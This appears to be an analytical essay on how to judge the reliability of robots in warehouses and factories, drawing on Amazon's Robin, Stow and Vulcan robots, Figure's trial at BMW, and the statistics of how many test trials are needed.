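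*ARMBench*, a set of images and videos that Mitash and colleagues collected from a picking robot in an Amazon warehouse, gives a rough example. It covers about 235,000 picks of about 190,000 different objects. At least 145,000 of those objects must appear only once, since each of the others accounts for two or more picks. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next pick is a new object is therefore between about 62% and 81%. The true figure for the warehouse may be lower, because a data set meant to show variety may be more varied than an ordinary week's orders.

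The estimate assumes that the mix of objects stays the same. It measures how much of the tail of rare objects the robot has not yet encountered, and it does not account for products introduced later.

A new product may also be easy to pick. A robot that has picked a thousand cardboard boxes will probably manage the next one, whatever is printed on it. If a few hundred physical types, such as rigid box, loose bag or round bottle, cover most of a million products, a gripper encounters far fewer rare types than the catalogue has rare products. This is the best argument against reading too much into the table, and the 2017 results support it. Counting types of failure instead of products would be more useful to a site manager.

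### A benchmark made from a warehouse's own stock

Unlike most benchmarks, *ARMBench* uses objects from real warehouse work. Mitash and colleagues note that earlier data sets from the Amazon challenges had at most 42 objects. *ARMBench* tests whether software can outline each object in a photo of a tote, identify the object the robot has picked, and detect defects, which are themselves rare. It does not measure whether a grasp would succeed.

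Outlining objects was the task most sensitive to changes in the scene. An outline counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. A standard network scored 0.72 out of 1 on totes like those it had trained on. It scored 0.25 on photos from another warehouse with a different background, scale and mix of objects, and 0.11 on totes packed tightly with copies of one product, which are common in warehouses. Newer networks would presumably do better, but training on a large, varied sample from one building didn't prepare this network for another.

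The identification test includes a version with unfamiliar products. The software compares the picked object with earlier photos of everything that should be in the tote. Using only the image taken before the pick, the better of two standard methods chose correctly 77.2% of the time. To simulate new arrivals, Mitash and colleagues removed the photos of the picked object in 20% of cases, and the score fell to 61.9%. This is almost exactly 80% of the earlier score, so the method did no worse on familiar objects, but it could not identify the objects without photos. A useful system would have to recognise when nothing matches, instead of naming the wrong product and losing track of the item.

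### Robin: learning from millions of picks

Amazon's Robin robots show how a large operator deals with variety. Robin takes packages from a jumbled pile on a conveyor and puts each one on a small mobile robot that carries it off to be sorted. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour et al., 2023) describes how Robin selects packages to pick.

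Software outlines the packages in the camera image and proposes several picks for each. A pick consists of a contact point, an angle, and which of the gripper's eight suction cups to switch on. The software then calculates features of each pick, such as the package's height, how flat its surface is, how many cups would touch it, how well they line up with it, and which packages lie on top of which. A model made of many small decision trees uses these features to estimate the pick's probability of success. The robot tries the most promising pick that it can reach without a collision.

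The model's features describe surfaces and positions rather than products, so it can rate kinds of packages that were not in its training data. Li and colleagues trained it on about 395,000 picks from Amazon's buildings. They deliberately included extra failures, nearly 60,000 in all, because an ordinary sample would have contained few.

During the evaluation period, the system picked more than 200 million packages with a 98% success rate. In a separate comparison of about 180,000 picks, robots using hand-written rules succeeded in 95.02% of picks and robots using the learned model in 96.20%, which is 23.7% fewer failures. In a larger test, with more than a million picks for each of six methods, the best rule-based method succeeded in 92.28% of picks and the best learned method in 93.73%. Success rates differ considerably between these tests, so the gain from learning is better established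 than any single success rate. By September 2023, the fleet had handled over two billion packages, according to *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023).

Two years later, *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) described a second model that shifts and rotates proposed picks to raise their estimated chance of success, rather than only choosing among them. Training it required data from only 1,000 real picks, because the researchers added small random changes to each pick and used the existing model to score the results. Over two million picks, half with the new method and half without, the rate of missed picks was 1.80% with the method and 2.23% without it, a relative reduction of about 20%.

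With a million picks in each group, chance alone would move either rate by only about 0.03 percentage points, so the improvement is real. But the software found no feasible pick in about 4.5% of cases with or without the new method, and the share of picks that lifted two or more packages rose from 0.84% to 0.89%. Li and colleagues ran the test in workcells that resemble Robin's, not in the live fleet.

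The fleet's size also helps with rare cases. Bhavana Chandrashekhar, who manages software development for Robin, says in Amazon Science's *Robin deals with a world where things are changing all around it* that some problems turn up only a few times in testing but more often at scale. At first the team had so few real mistakes to learn from that it had to imagine how the robot might fail. Later, whenever the vision software had low confidence in its reading of an image, the system automatically sent the image to a person for labelling and added it to the training data. Key parts of the software retrain twice a week. Within six months, the team halved the number of packages that the vision system couldn't pick and cut its errors by a factor of ten.

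Frequent retraining also helps a system handle changes such as new tape or holiday packaging. A one-off benchmark score is of little use for judging such a system, because the software running on the next shift may differ from the version that was tested.

Packages are easier to pick than the products inside them. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) studied robots that pick unpacked products from totes at Amazon. Its examples of difficult items include a heavy box, a plush toy, a transparent container and a round bottle of protein powder. Successful picks outnumbered failures by about 11 to 1 in the data, a success rate of about 92% if the data are a representative sample. Pre-training on warehouse images helped more than pre-training on general images, and most of the gain came from 1% of the available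 warehouse data, which is encouraging for smaller companies with less data.

### Declining an item, or asking a person

A deployed robot doesn't have to handle every item. In a trial of Amazon's Vulcan robot for picking from crowded fabric shelves, software sent items to a manual station if it could find no safe way to pick them. According to BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines*, the robot succeeded in 4,690 of the 5,157 extractions it attempted (90.9%), which was 71.5% of the 6,561 requests the warehouse had assigned it. Amazon's stowing robots are also limited in which items they take.

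Both percentages are correct, and a buyer needs both. The higher one measures how well the robot does the work it accepts, and the lower one measures how much work it saves people. Most benchmarks have no equivalent of the lower figure, because they don't let a policy decline a task.

A remote operator can also take over briefly. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses and took part in the $\pi_{0.6}$ trials. Ultra writes that variation in items, packaging, machinery and workflow had created many rare problems that made this job impossible to automate. Its robots now do most of the work, and a remote team steps in when the model has trouble. One robot ran a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, as it is for the laundry robots in the same post, people helped for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour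 shift. As with the other trial results, the companies chose what to publish.

Remote help mainly shortens the wait after a failure. The robot with a one-minute cycle and a 5% failure rate made 46 good units an hour when each failure took five minutes to clear. If a remote worker could finish each failed item in 20 seconds, it would make 59. This works only when the robot can still do the job under remote control, so it doesn't help when a box has burst or a gripper has broken.

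Each intervention also produces a recording of how a person solved a hard case, which Ultra uses to train the next model. The laundry company Weave found that interventions per load fell by 50% and missed grasps by 42% when Physical Intelligence included Weave's own recordings in the model's pre-training. The robot therefore gets better at the rare cases its own site produces, which no public benchmark would contain.

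### Factories with a few known parts

Unfamiliar products are not a problem at a lathe that receives only one type of blank. A test on the actual parts includes every product the robot will handle, so its results should carry over better than those of a warehouse test on 50 products out of a million.

Familiar objects can also cause failures in unusual situations. In the 2015 challenge, the organisers had fixed the list of products in advance, but packaging and lighting still varied. Another robot there failed because the item's position led the arm to turn in a way that wound the suction hose around it, which the team had never encountered in testing. Li and colleagues traced a sizeable share of the mistakes made by Robin's model to hardware problems, such as a faulty suction cup, that would have happened with any package. Amazon Science also mentions a broken light and an address label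 stuck to the conveyor belt. Factories have similar problems, such as a burr on a casting, a bent tray, an oily gripper pad or sunlight through an open loading door. The competition and warehouse examples don't show how often such failures happen in a machine shop.

Individually rare situations can add up. Suppose there are 100 possible faults at the lathe, and each affects one cycle in 10,000. At 18 parts an hour, any particular fault would occur about once every 23 days of continuous running, but together they would spoil about 1% of cycles, or one every five or six hours. An acceptance test of 500 cycles would typically reveal five of the faults, once each, and fixing those would leave the other 95.

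Suppose a robot fails in five of 500 test cycles, a 99% success rate. If each failure comes from a different fault, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next cycle brings an unfamiliar fault is 5/500, or 1%, which is about right. If the same fault caused all five failures, the estimate is zero, and fixing that fault would probably remove most of the problem.

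## Failures that cost time and failures that cost money

Even if a site-wide success rate weights rare products properly, it still counts a defect, such as a dropped item, the same as an unproductive cycle, which harms nothing and loses only the time until the next try. Amazon has published an unusually detailed count of both from robots that put stock onto shelves in a working warehouse.

### Putting an item into a crowded bin

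*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the job of stowing items in Amazon's warehouses and the system that does it. Amazon keeps much of its stock in pods, which are tall fabric bookcases divided into bins. Mobile robots carry the pods to stations around the edge of the storage area, where workers fill them or pick from them. Each bin holds a tight mix of unrelated products, and has a lip along the bottom and elastic bands across the front to keep the contents in while the pod moves. To stow an item, a worker pulls the bands aside, squeezes the contents together with one hand and slides the new item in with the other. Amazon's workers do this more than 14 billion times a year.

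The robotic system splits the job between a person and several specialised machines. The person takes each item out of its tote, checks for damage and for items the robots should not handle, such as liquids, and puts it on a conveyor. One person feeds three robot stations. Each station keeps up to 32 items in a wall of slots, so the software can choose an item that suits the space available instead of taking whichever comes next.

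When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it through the bands, and software predicts how much room the robot could make in each bin. A small arm turns the chosen item with a foam disc so it will fit well. Another machine hooks the bands and pulls them away. The main arm grips the item between two paddles, whose built-in conveyor belts feed it into the bin. The gripper also has a thin metal plank for pushing the bin's contents aside.

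The robot uses the plank only when it has to. In a direct insert, it puts the item straight into free space. Hudson and colleagues group laying an item flat on top of others with direct inserts. In a bin sweep, the robot first slides the plank in and pushes the contents towards one side.

### What happened in 100,000 attempts

Human observers checked the outcome of each of the 100,000 most recent attempts.

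| | All attempts | Direct inserts and stacking | Bin sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Successful | 85.86% | 90.72% | 66.67% |
| Unproductive | 9.31% | 5.68% | 23.66% |
| Defect | 4.83% | 3.60% | 9.68% |

Most of the defects were dropped items, which occurred in 3.77% of all attempts. These include items already in the pod that fell out during the attempt. Damage occurred in 0.24% of attempts. The remaining defects, in 0.82% of attempts, were problems such as an item sticking out of its bin, which could cause trouble once the pod moved.

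In March 2025, the robots stowed an average of 224 units per hour, while people working on the same floor stowed 243. At an 86% success rate, a robot needs about 261 attempts an hour to stow 224 units. If the shares in the table held throughout the month, about 24 of those attempts were unproductive and 12 or 13 ended in a defect. About ten of the defects were drops, and the robot damaged something roughly every hour and a half.

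The 86% success rate also depends on how full the pods are. If fuller pods made the robot sweep in half of its attempts instead of a fifth, the rate would fall to about 79% with no change in the robot. Never sweeping would raise the rate to 91% but leave usable space empty.

Most benchmarks allow retries until time runs out, so a benchmark could report another figure for the same robot. If the stowing robot could retry every item it still held, with the same chances each time, it would stow about 95% of items correctly and cause a defect with the other 5%. With only one try per item, it would stow 86% correctly.

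### Catching a failure before it becomes a drop

Too little room in the bin often causes both drops and unproductive cycles. A failed attempt ends harmlessly if the robot detects the problem in time. After a sweep, it compares the space it has made with the width of the item in its gripper. If the space is too small, it returns the item to the wall of slots. During insertion, it monitors whether the belts have stalled and whether the gripper is still as wide as the item. If the item has hit something and is still in the gripper, the belts reverse and pull it back in.

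These checks let the robot attempt tight fits without losing the item each time. They work less well on soft or thin items, which don't reliably push back on the sensors. Hudson and colleagues describe a soft toy in a plastic bag that caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and slid to the floor. They expect the robot will need to watch the item with cameras during insertion to prevent this.

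Retries also take time. An unproductive direct insert takes 18.2 seconds on average, against 10.9 for a successful one, because the robot has to put the item back. A direct insert that ends in a defect takes only 10.2 seconds, so by cycle time alone, the robot loses less time by dropping an item than by putting it back. Cycle time doesn't include the time someone spends picking the item up.

### Accepting risk to raise output

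The software that matches items to bins takes some of these risks on purpose. Changing pods takes about six seconds, during which the robot stows nothing, so it can be worth trying one more difficult item before the pod leaves. In a version of the planner that uses learned predictions, the software picks the attempt with the best expected rate:

$$E[\text{rate}] = p\,\frac{N+1}{T+t_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{N}{T+t_0}$$

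Here $N$ is the number of items the robot has stowed so far in the period, and $T$ is the time that has taken. The attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and it takes $t_1$ if it succeeds and $t_0$ if it fails. Models trained on past attempts predict $p$, $t_1$ and $t_0$ from features such as the item's size, the room in the bin and the type of movement.

Suppose the robot has stowed 100 items in 1,600 seconds, a rate of 225 an hour. An average direct insert would raise the expected rate to 225.5, and an average sweep would lower it to 224.3. If nearly full pods had slowed the robot to 100 items in 3,000 seconds, or 120 an hour, the same sweep would raise the expected rate slightly. The planner therefore takes more risks when work is going slowly.

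Hudson and colleagues tested this learned planner at one station against the simpler one that had produced the 100,000 outcomes. The simpler planner tries types of movement in order of their past success and prioritizes putting the largest item into the smallest space that will hold it. The software randomly assigned each arriving pod to one of the two planners. The simpler planner averaged 307.6 units per hour over 695 pods, and the learned one averaged 326 over 227 pods. If the learned planner were no better, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time.

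Both rates are far above the month's average of 224, so the relative gain of about 6% is more informative than either rate. But the published result covers only speed, so it doesn't show whether the faster planner also dropped more items. The equation has one term for failure, which distinguishes a dropped item from one still in the gripper only by the seconds each takes.

Ignoring this difference seems to have led to a bad choice elsewhere in the system. In 4.8% of stows, the machine that opens the bands failed to clear them completely. The robot carried on because trying the insertion took only one to four more seconds and 60% of these stows still succeeded. But these cases caused 19% of all drops, sometimes because a band flung the item back out. By these figures, about 15% of such attempts ended in a drop, or one drop for every four items stowed. A person stowing 243 items an hour takes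 about 15 seconds per item, so four stows save a minute of work. If clearing up a dropped item takes longer than that, the robot should have stopped. Hudson and colleagues write that this behaviour has to change as the system grows, and they are developing a model that decides when to abort.

### Same success rate, different value

How much the failures cost depends mostly on how long people take to clear them up, which the paper does not report. Suppose each defect takes two minutes, counting the time to notice it, fetch the item, inspect it and correct the stock record. In an hour, the robot does work that would take a person about 55 minutes. The person feeding the three stations spends 20 minutes of each hour on each one, which leaves a saving of 35 minutes per station before anyone deals with a defect.

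The table compares the robot as measured with three hypothetical versions, using the published cycle times. All other time per attempt stays the same.

| Version of the robot | Success rate | Units per hour | Defects per hour | Human work saved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 86% | 224 | 13 | 10 minutes |
| Unproductive cycles cut to 3% | 92% | 249 | 13 | 15 minutes |
| Every failure is an unproductive cycle | 86% | 219 | 0 | 34 minutes |
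| Every failure is a drop | 86% | 234 | 38 | None; it adds 39 minutes |

Two robots with the same 86% success rate differ by more than an hour of human work for every hour they run. The robot whose failures are all drops is also the faster one, so reporting units per hour as well would not reveal the problem and could make the worse robot look better. A benchmark that scores success rate would also favor the less useful improvement. Cutting unproductive cycles to 3%, the long-term aim that Hudson and colleagues give, adds six percentage points to the success rate but only five minutes to the saving. Turning every defect into a harmless retry more than triples the saving without changing the success rate.

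The two minutes per defect is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At half a minute per defect, the robot as measured would save 29 minutes of work an hour. At just under three minutes, it would save nothing. The calculation also leaves out the value of damaged goods, the cost of the robot and the defects that people cause. Hudson and colleagues compare the speed of robots and people but not how often each drops things, so readers can't tell from the paper how much more often the robot does.

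They write that "further scaling will require a disproportionate focus on reducing defects." They also consider damage so costly that the system is commercially viable only if damage stays very rare. Reducing defects would also prevent some of the damage, since more than a quarter of it came from items hitting the floor. Another 14% came from books damaged as they went in, and 10% from light boxes that the gripper crushed because it always squeezes with the same force. Adjusting the grip to the item's weight should be an easy fix for the boxes, but damage to books is harder to prevent because a very small overlap with a neighbouring item is enough to fold the pages.

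The labour calculation also leaves out a benefit. Robots can handle the top rows of the pods, which workers need a step ladder to reach. Hudson and colleagues estimate that this would raise the workers' rate by 4.5% and make the job safer. A robot that is slower than a person can therefore still raise the output of the whole floor.

### The picking robot's failures

In *Vulcan Pick*, Park, Kulick and colleagues report that Amazon's Vulcan picking robot succeeded in 90.9% of 5,157 attempts. About 6% of attempts (308) were harmless misses in which the item stayed in the bin, usually because the suction cup did not hold or the item hit the lip or the bands on its way out. Another 3% or so were defects. The robot pulled out more than one item 121 times, dropped items outside the catching area 20 times, took the wrong item 16 times and damaged something seven times.

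Part of the robot's design makes failures less serious without necessarily preventing them. Items come out of a pod sideways, so they start to fall as soon as they leave the bin. Park and colleagues considered gripping the items more securely, but instead built a conveyor that rises to the height of the bin and catches whatever comes out. An unwanted second item usually lands on the belt, although someone still has to put it back in stock. Only 0.4% of attempts ended with an item falling outside the conveyor. The stowing robot dropped items ten times as often, but it does a different job, so the conveyor may not explain the whole difference.

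The robot also follows the item with a camera while pulling. If it starts to drag a neighbouring item along, it pauses and pushes both back, which turns a likely defect into a retry. These adjustments, including retries after the suction fails, raised its success rate from 86% to 91%. Each station has two picking systems, so each can work at half the speed and spend longer on difficult items, which Park and colleagues say reduces defects.

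The robot refused 19.4% of the requests that reached it. After each refusal, a mobile robot has to carry the whole pod to a station with a person, which adds traffic to a busy floor. Software now screens requests before the pod sets out, using photos of each bin. Before Amazon introduced this check, the robot failed to plan a pick for more than 60% of requests. Refusing a request before the pod moves causes almost no disruption, so the effect of a given refusal rate depends on when the refusals happen.

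### Vulcan since the trials

Amazon has expanded Vulcan gradually. In May 2025, Amazon Science's *How Amazon's Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* reported that the robots had completed a pilot and were ready for beta testing. BTW Media reports that the pilot used six stowing robots in Spokane, Washington, and that Amazon planned 30 more there and a larger installation in Germany.

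In October 2026, Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, said the company had more than a million robots but only several thousand arms that handle goods or packages. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (虎嗅网, 2026), citing an interview with Ars Technica, reports that he expects Amazon to use its Vulcan robot more widely in 2027. Amazon told investors that it would more than double its robot arms in 2026.

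*Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms, as one of Amazon's newest technologies. Four months later, Amazon added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, though it would keep using the underlying technology.

Defects could still be slowing Vulcan's expansion, but cost, hardware supply or the work of fitting the robots into existing buildings could explain the slow pace equally well. Newer defect rates would help settle this. BTW Media lists damage and recovery time among the figures Amazon would need to publish before outsiders could judge its robots properly.

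### When 86% is enough and 99% is not

An 86% success rate can be good enough to deploy the stowing robot because most of its failures waste only seconds, the pods have dozens of bins to try, and people handle the items it can't. Hudson and colleagues report that Amazon was already installing it on a larger scale, even though defects were still too high.

A stowing robot that succeeded 99% of the time could be a worse purchase than the real one if every failure damaged the item. Its damage rate would be four times the real robot's. At 261 attempts an hour, it would ruin two or three items. If they were worth $20 each, it would destroy about $52 of stock an hour, roughly twice the cost of a worker paid $25 an hour. If the failures were instead drops that took two minutes each to clear up, they would add about five minutes of work an hour, and the robot would be far better than the real one.

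Suppose a robot loading the lathe fails to seat the blank in 14% of attempts, but always notices, keeps hold of the blank and tries again. Each retry takes 20 seconds, so the station makes 17.7 parts an hour instead of 18. Another robot seats the blank correctly 99% of the time, but leaves it crooked the other 1%. No sensor detects the error, and the lathe cuts a bad part. Loading 100 blanks by hand takes about 33 minutes, or $14 of a worker's time at the same wage. If the one bad part in 100 costs more than that in scrap and tooling, the second robot loses money on every batch of 100.

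The most expensive failures may also be too rare for a benchmark to measure reliably. The stowing robot damaged something about once in 410 attempts, so a typical benchmark run of 500 rollouts would include about one such case on average, and often none.

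## How reliable a robot must be, and how many trials show it

How reliable a robot must be depends on what each failure costs, so a 99.9% success rate can be far too strict for one station and too lax for another. A buyer can work out the required success rate from a few facts about the job. That rate determines how many trials it takes to show that a robot meets it, which is usually many more than a robotics paper reports.

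### How many robots one person can look after

Take again the robot with a one-minute cycle and failures that take five minutes to clear. If it fails in 1% of cycles, it runs for 100 minutes on average and then needs five minutes of someone's time. Each robot therefore occupies an attendant for 5 minutes in every 105, and an attendant who did nothing else could look after 21 of them. In the symbols of the throughput formula ($c$ for cycle time, $f$ for failure rate, $r$ for clearing time), the number of robots per attendant is

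$$n = \frac{c + f r}{f r} = 1 + \frac{c}{f r}$$

| Cycles that fail | Robots per attendant | Good units per hour, all robots together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 228 |
| 1% | 21 | about 1,190 |
| 0.1% | about 200 | about 12,000 |

A person working by hand at the robot's pace would make 60 units an hour. Even with robots that fail in 5% of cycles, one person could produce nearly four times as much, as long as a stopped robot doesn't delay other work.

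The table ignores the time a robot waits when the attendant is already clearing another. Under the standard queueing model, with random failures and clearing times that vary around five minutes, 21 robots are too many for one attendant. A stopped robot would be out of action for about 21 minutes on average instead of five, and only about 17 robots would be running at any moment. With ten robots, the average stop would last about eight minutes, but the attendant would be idle more than half the time. A real plant would choose a number in between, or give the attendant other work that can wait.

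### What a stopped line does to the threshold

Suppose a worker costs $25 an hour and makes one unit a minute by hand, and the robot costs $10 an hour to own and run. Each minute of trouble-free work saves 42 cents of labour and uses 17 cents of robot time, a gain of 25 cents. A failure that stops the robot for five minutes costs about $3.33: 42 cents for the unit not made, 83 cents for the idle robot, and $2.08 for the attendant.

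The robot breaks even when the gains from all its cycles equal the losses from the failed ones. If $m$ is the gain per cycle and $C$ the cost of a failure, the highest failure rate it can afford is

$$f^{*} = \frac{m}{C}$$

With these numbers, a robot can fail up to 7.5% of the time before it loses money, so one that succeeds 93% of the time would just about break even. It would have to be more reliable if it fed a production line that has to stop whenever the robot does, because each failure would then also halt the whole line for five minutes.

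| Cost of a stopped line, per minute | Cost of one failure | Highest affordable failure rate | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.33 | 7.5% | 13 minutes |
| $10 | $53 | 0.47% | 3.5 hours |
| $50 | $253 | 0.1% | 17 hours |
| $500 | $2,503 | 0.01% | A week of non-stop running |

So the right threshold for this robot is 99.9% if stopping the line costs $50 a minute. The prices are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Once downtime makes up most of the cost, a line that costs ten times as much to stop needs a robot that fails a tenth as often.

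Engineers can sometimes move a station up the table without improving the robot. If the station works a little faster than the line and a rack between them holds ten minutes' worth of parts, a five-minute stop at the station doesn't interrupt the line. The threshold then falls back towards 7.5%. A robot that puts parts straight into the next machine has no such buffer.

### Figure's robots at BMW

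One job of this kind is among the few in factories with published reliability targets. Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, ran its Figure 02 model for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes how the robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them and fed them into the main line. The robot had to place the parts to within 5 millimetres in about two seconds.

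Figure AI set three targets. The robot had to complete a cycle, in which it loads three parts, in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for the loading itself. It had to put all three parts in the right place in more than 99% of cycles per shift. It had to complete each shift with no interventions, which the company defines as times a person must pause or reset the robot.

A ten-hour shift fits 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so the accuracy target allows four failed cycles a shift. If each failure needed a person for five minutes, the robot would lose about 14 cycles, or 3% of its output. That would be tolerable if it affected only the robot, but each stop could also hold up the welding arms behind it. The intervention target allows none of these stops.

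Both targets are stricter than they look because the number of failures varies by chance from shift to shift. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would have more than four failures in about four shifts out of ten. To meet the accuracy target in 19 shifts out of 20, it would need a true rate of about 99.5%. If every failure required a person, it would need a rate of about 99.99%, or one failure in some 8,400 cycles, to meet the intervention target equally often.

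The two targets are consistent only if the robot corrects nearly all its own mistakes. At 99.5% it would make about two mistakes a shift and would have to correct roughly 97% of them unaided. The policies tested on LIBERO-Recover recovered from only a third of the easiest kind of failure. A worker beside the fixture could also nudge a part into place without pausing the robot, which would not count as an intervention under the company's definition.

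Figure AI published three targets for the trial, but Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots took part and that the company shared no data on how well they met those targets. The company did publish totals of more than 1,250 hours of running, more than 90,000 parts and more than 30,000 cars. It also said the robot's forearm failed most often, and it redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model.

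At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds over 1,250 hours. At the target pace of 84 seconds, the robots would have loaded about 160,000 parts in that time. They were not necessarily slow, since the line may often have had no car ready and the running time may include tests and slower early weeks. But the totals are not evidence that the robots met the 84-second target, let alone the 99% target.

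BMW was satisfied enough to continue. Torka, writing for the company in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, says the project showed that humanoid robots can safely do precise, repeatable work under real production conditions. *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026) reports that the newer Figure 03 joined the plant in June 2026 for a different job. The robot takes unsorted parts from large containers and places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them. An automatic vehicle then takes the trolley to the line.

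The new job requires a different level of reliability. The robot fills the trolley ahead of time, so a short stop should matter less than it did at the welding fixture. A part in the wrong slot could matter more, because it might go unnoticed until a worker reaches for it beside the wrong car. BMW has published no success rates or intervention counts for this work either. According to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026), the company is also expanding humanoid tests at its Leipzig plant.

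### Contracts that depend on trials

Other buyers have made large orders conditional on results in their own buildings. In November 2026 the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik agreed to work towards as many as 1,000 Apollo humanoids in GXO's warehouses over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the rollout depends on trials in live warehouses, which begin in 2027. The companies will assess each use, such as picking, packing or moving totes, against productivity, safety and operational targets they set together. They plan to start the first deployments in North America in late 2027 if the robots meet the targets.

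The announcement gives no values for these targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are. GXO has worked with Apptronik since 2024, but what it has seen so far has not been enough for it to commit to the full number. It is also judging each use separately, which makes sense if failure has different consequences in each.

Lower success rates can be enough where failures do little harm. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from the Chinese company Aitu that separate pieces of fabric and lay them out for sewing. For one type of garment and one fabric, the company reports that the robots separate the pieces correctly 97% of the time, and that more than 98% of the resulting sewing passes inspection. Aitu, which sells the robots, estimates that one would pay for itself in about 18 months, but the factories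 are still running trials. Still, a 3% failure rate is plausibly acceptable when a failure leaves two pieces of cloth stuck together.

### What a clean run of trials shows

Whatever the threshold is, a buyer needs evidence that the robot meets it. Suppose a robot succeeds in all 20 trials of a test. A robot that succeeds only 86% of the time would do the same in about one such test in 20, so the result cannot reasonably rule out a success rate that low.

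The same reasoning works for any number of trials. A robot that fails with probability $f$ completes $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-f)^n$, if the trials are independent. The largest failure rate that remains believable is the one for which this probability has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3.

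| Trials without a failure | Success rate the robot very probably exceeds | Running time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 86% | 20 minutes |
| 50 | 94% | 50 minutes |
| 300 | 99% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 99.99% | 3 weeks |

Resetting the scene between trials makes laboratory tests much longer. At the pace of the OpenVLA evaluations, 3,000 rollouts would take about 120 hours of labour. A working line completes that many cycles in normal operation. Figure's 30,000 cycles at BMW would be enough to check a claim of 99.9% reliability several times over if the company published the log.

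The rule also applies to some factory trials. People's Daily Online reports a maker's claim that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error. This is better evidence than any 20-trial test, but it is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.13%, or one failure every 2.7 hours on average at the same pace. All the tasks came from a single day, and the maker chose which trial to describe.

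The rule of three assumes independent trials. If one jam on a line typically spoils three cycles in a row, showing a 99.9% success rate takes about 9,000 clean cycles instead of 3,000. If a fault occurs only on hot afternoons, or after the motors have run for eight hours, a test run only on cool mornings will not reveal it, however many cycles it includes.

### When some trials fail

Most tests include a few failures, and testers then usually use a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If testers compute 95% intervals in the same way for many experiments, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true rate. In an NVIDIA example, a policy succeeds in 90% of its rollouts. The interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9% with 70 rollouts, and from 88.0% to 91.8% with 1,030.

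For rates that are not too close to 0% or 100%, the half-width of the interval is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the observed success rate. Because of the square root, halving the width takes four times as many trials. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, a benchmark for picking with a real robot arm, puts the number needed for a margin of 5 points either way at about 380. That is the figure for a policy that succeeds half the time, which is the hardest case. At 70% the formula gives about 320 trials, and at 95% only 73.

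The last number is misleading, though, because a result of 95% give or take 5 points covers both a robot that fails in a tenth of its cycles and one that never fails, which a plant manager would treat very differently. For reliable robots, a precise failure rate matters more than a precise success rate, and its precision depends on how many failures the testers have seen. Estimating the failure rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 100 failures. A robot with a one-minute cycle that fails once in 1,000 cycles would need about ten weeks of non-stop running to produce them.

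Each failure during a test also increases the number of trials needed to show that a robot meets a threshold. Showing 99% takes about 300 trials if none of them fails, about 470 if one does and about 630 if two do. A buyer who insists on 300 trials without a failure will reject many good robots. A robot with a true success rate of 99.5% fails half as often as the threshold allows, but it would pass only 22% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, without making it easier for a 99% robot to pass, the buyer would need to run about 1,950 trials and allow up to 12 failures. A short test therefore works only for robots that are much better than they need to be.

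### How many trials researchers run

Robotics papers rarely come close to these numbers. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested VLAs and related policies on real robots. The papers most often ran 10 to 20 trials of each policy on each task. The $\pi_0$ paper ran about ten trials per task, and the GR00T N1 paper ran three trials with each of five objects. None reported confidence intervals or tested whether differences between policies could be due to chance.

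Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. Some of these papers tested many tasks, so their averages are more precise. RT-2, an early VLA, had around 6,000 trials. But a factory usually cares about a single task, and the evidence for each task is still 10 or 20 trials.

Comparing two similar policies takes more trials than measuring one. Arkhangelskiy calculates that detecting a 5-point difference between two policies tested under matched conditions takes 600 to 1,500 trials of each, depending on how often one succeeds where the other fails. This assumes a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. In PhAIL, about 35 trials per policy and object were not enough to distinguish the two best policies. Measuring how long each success took, as well as whether it happened, greatly reduces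 the number of trials needed.

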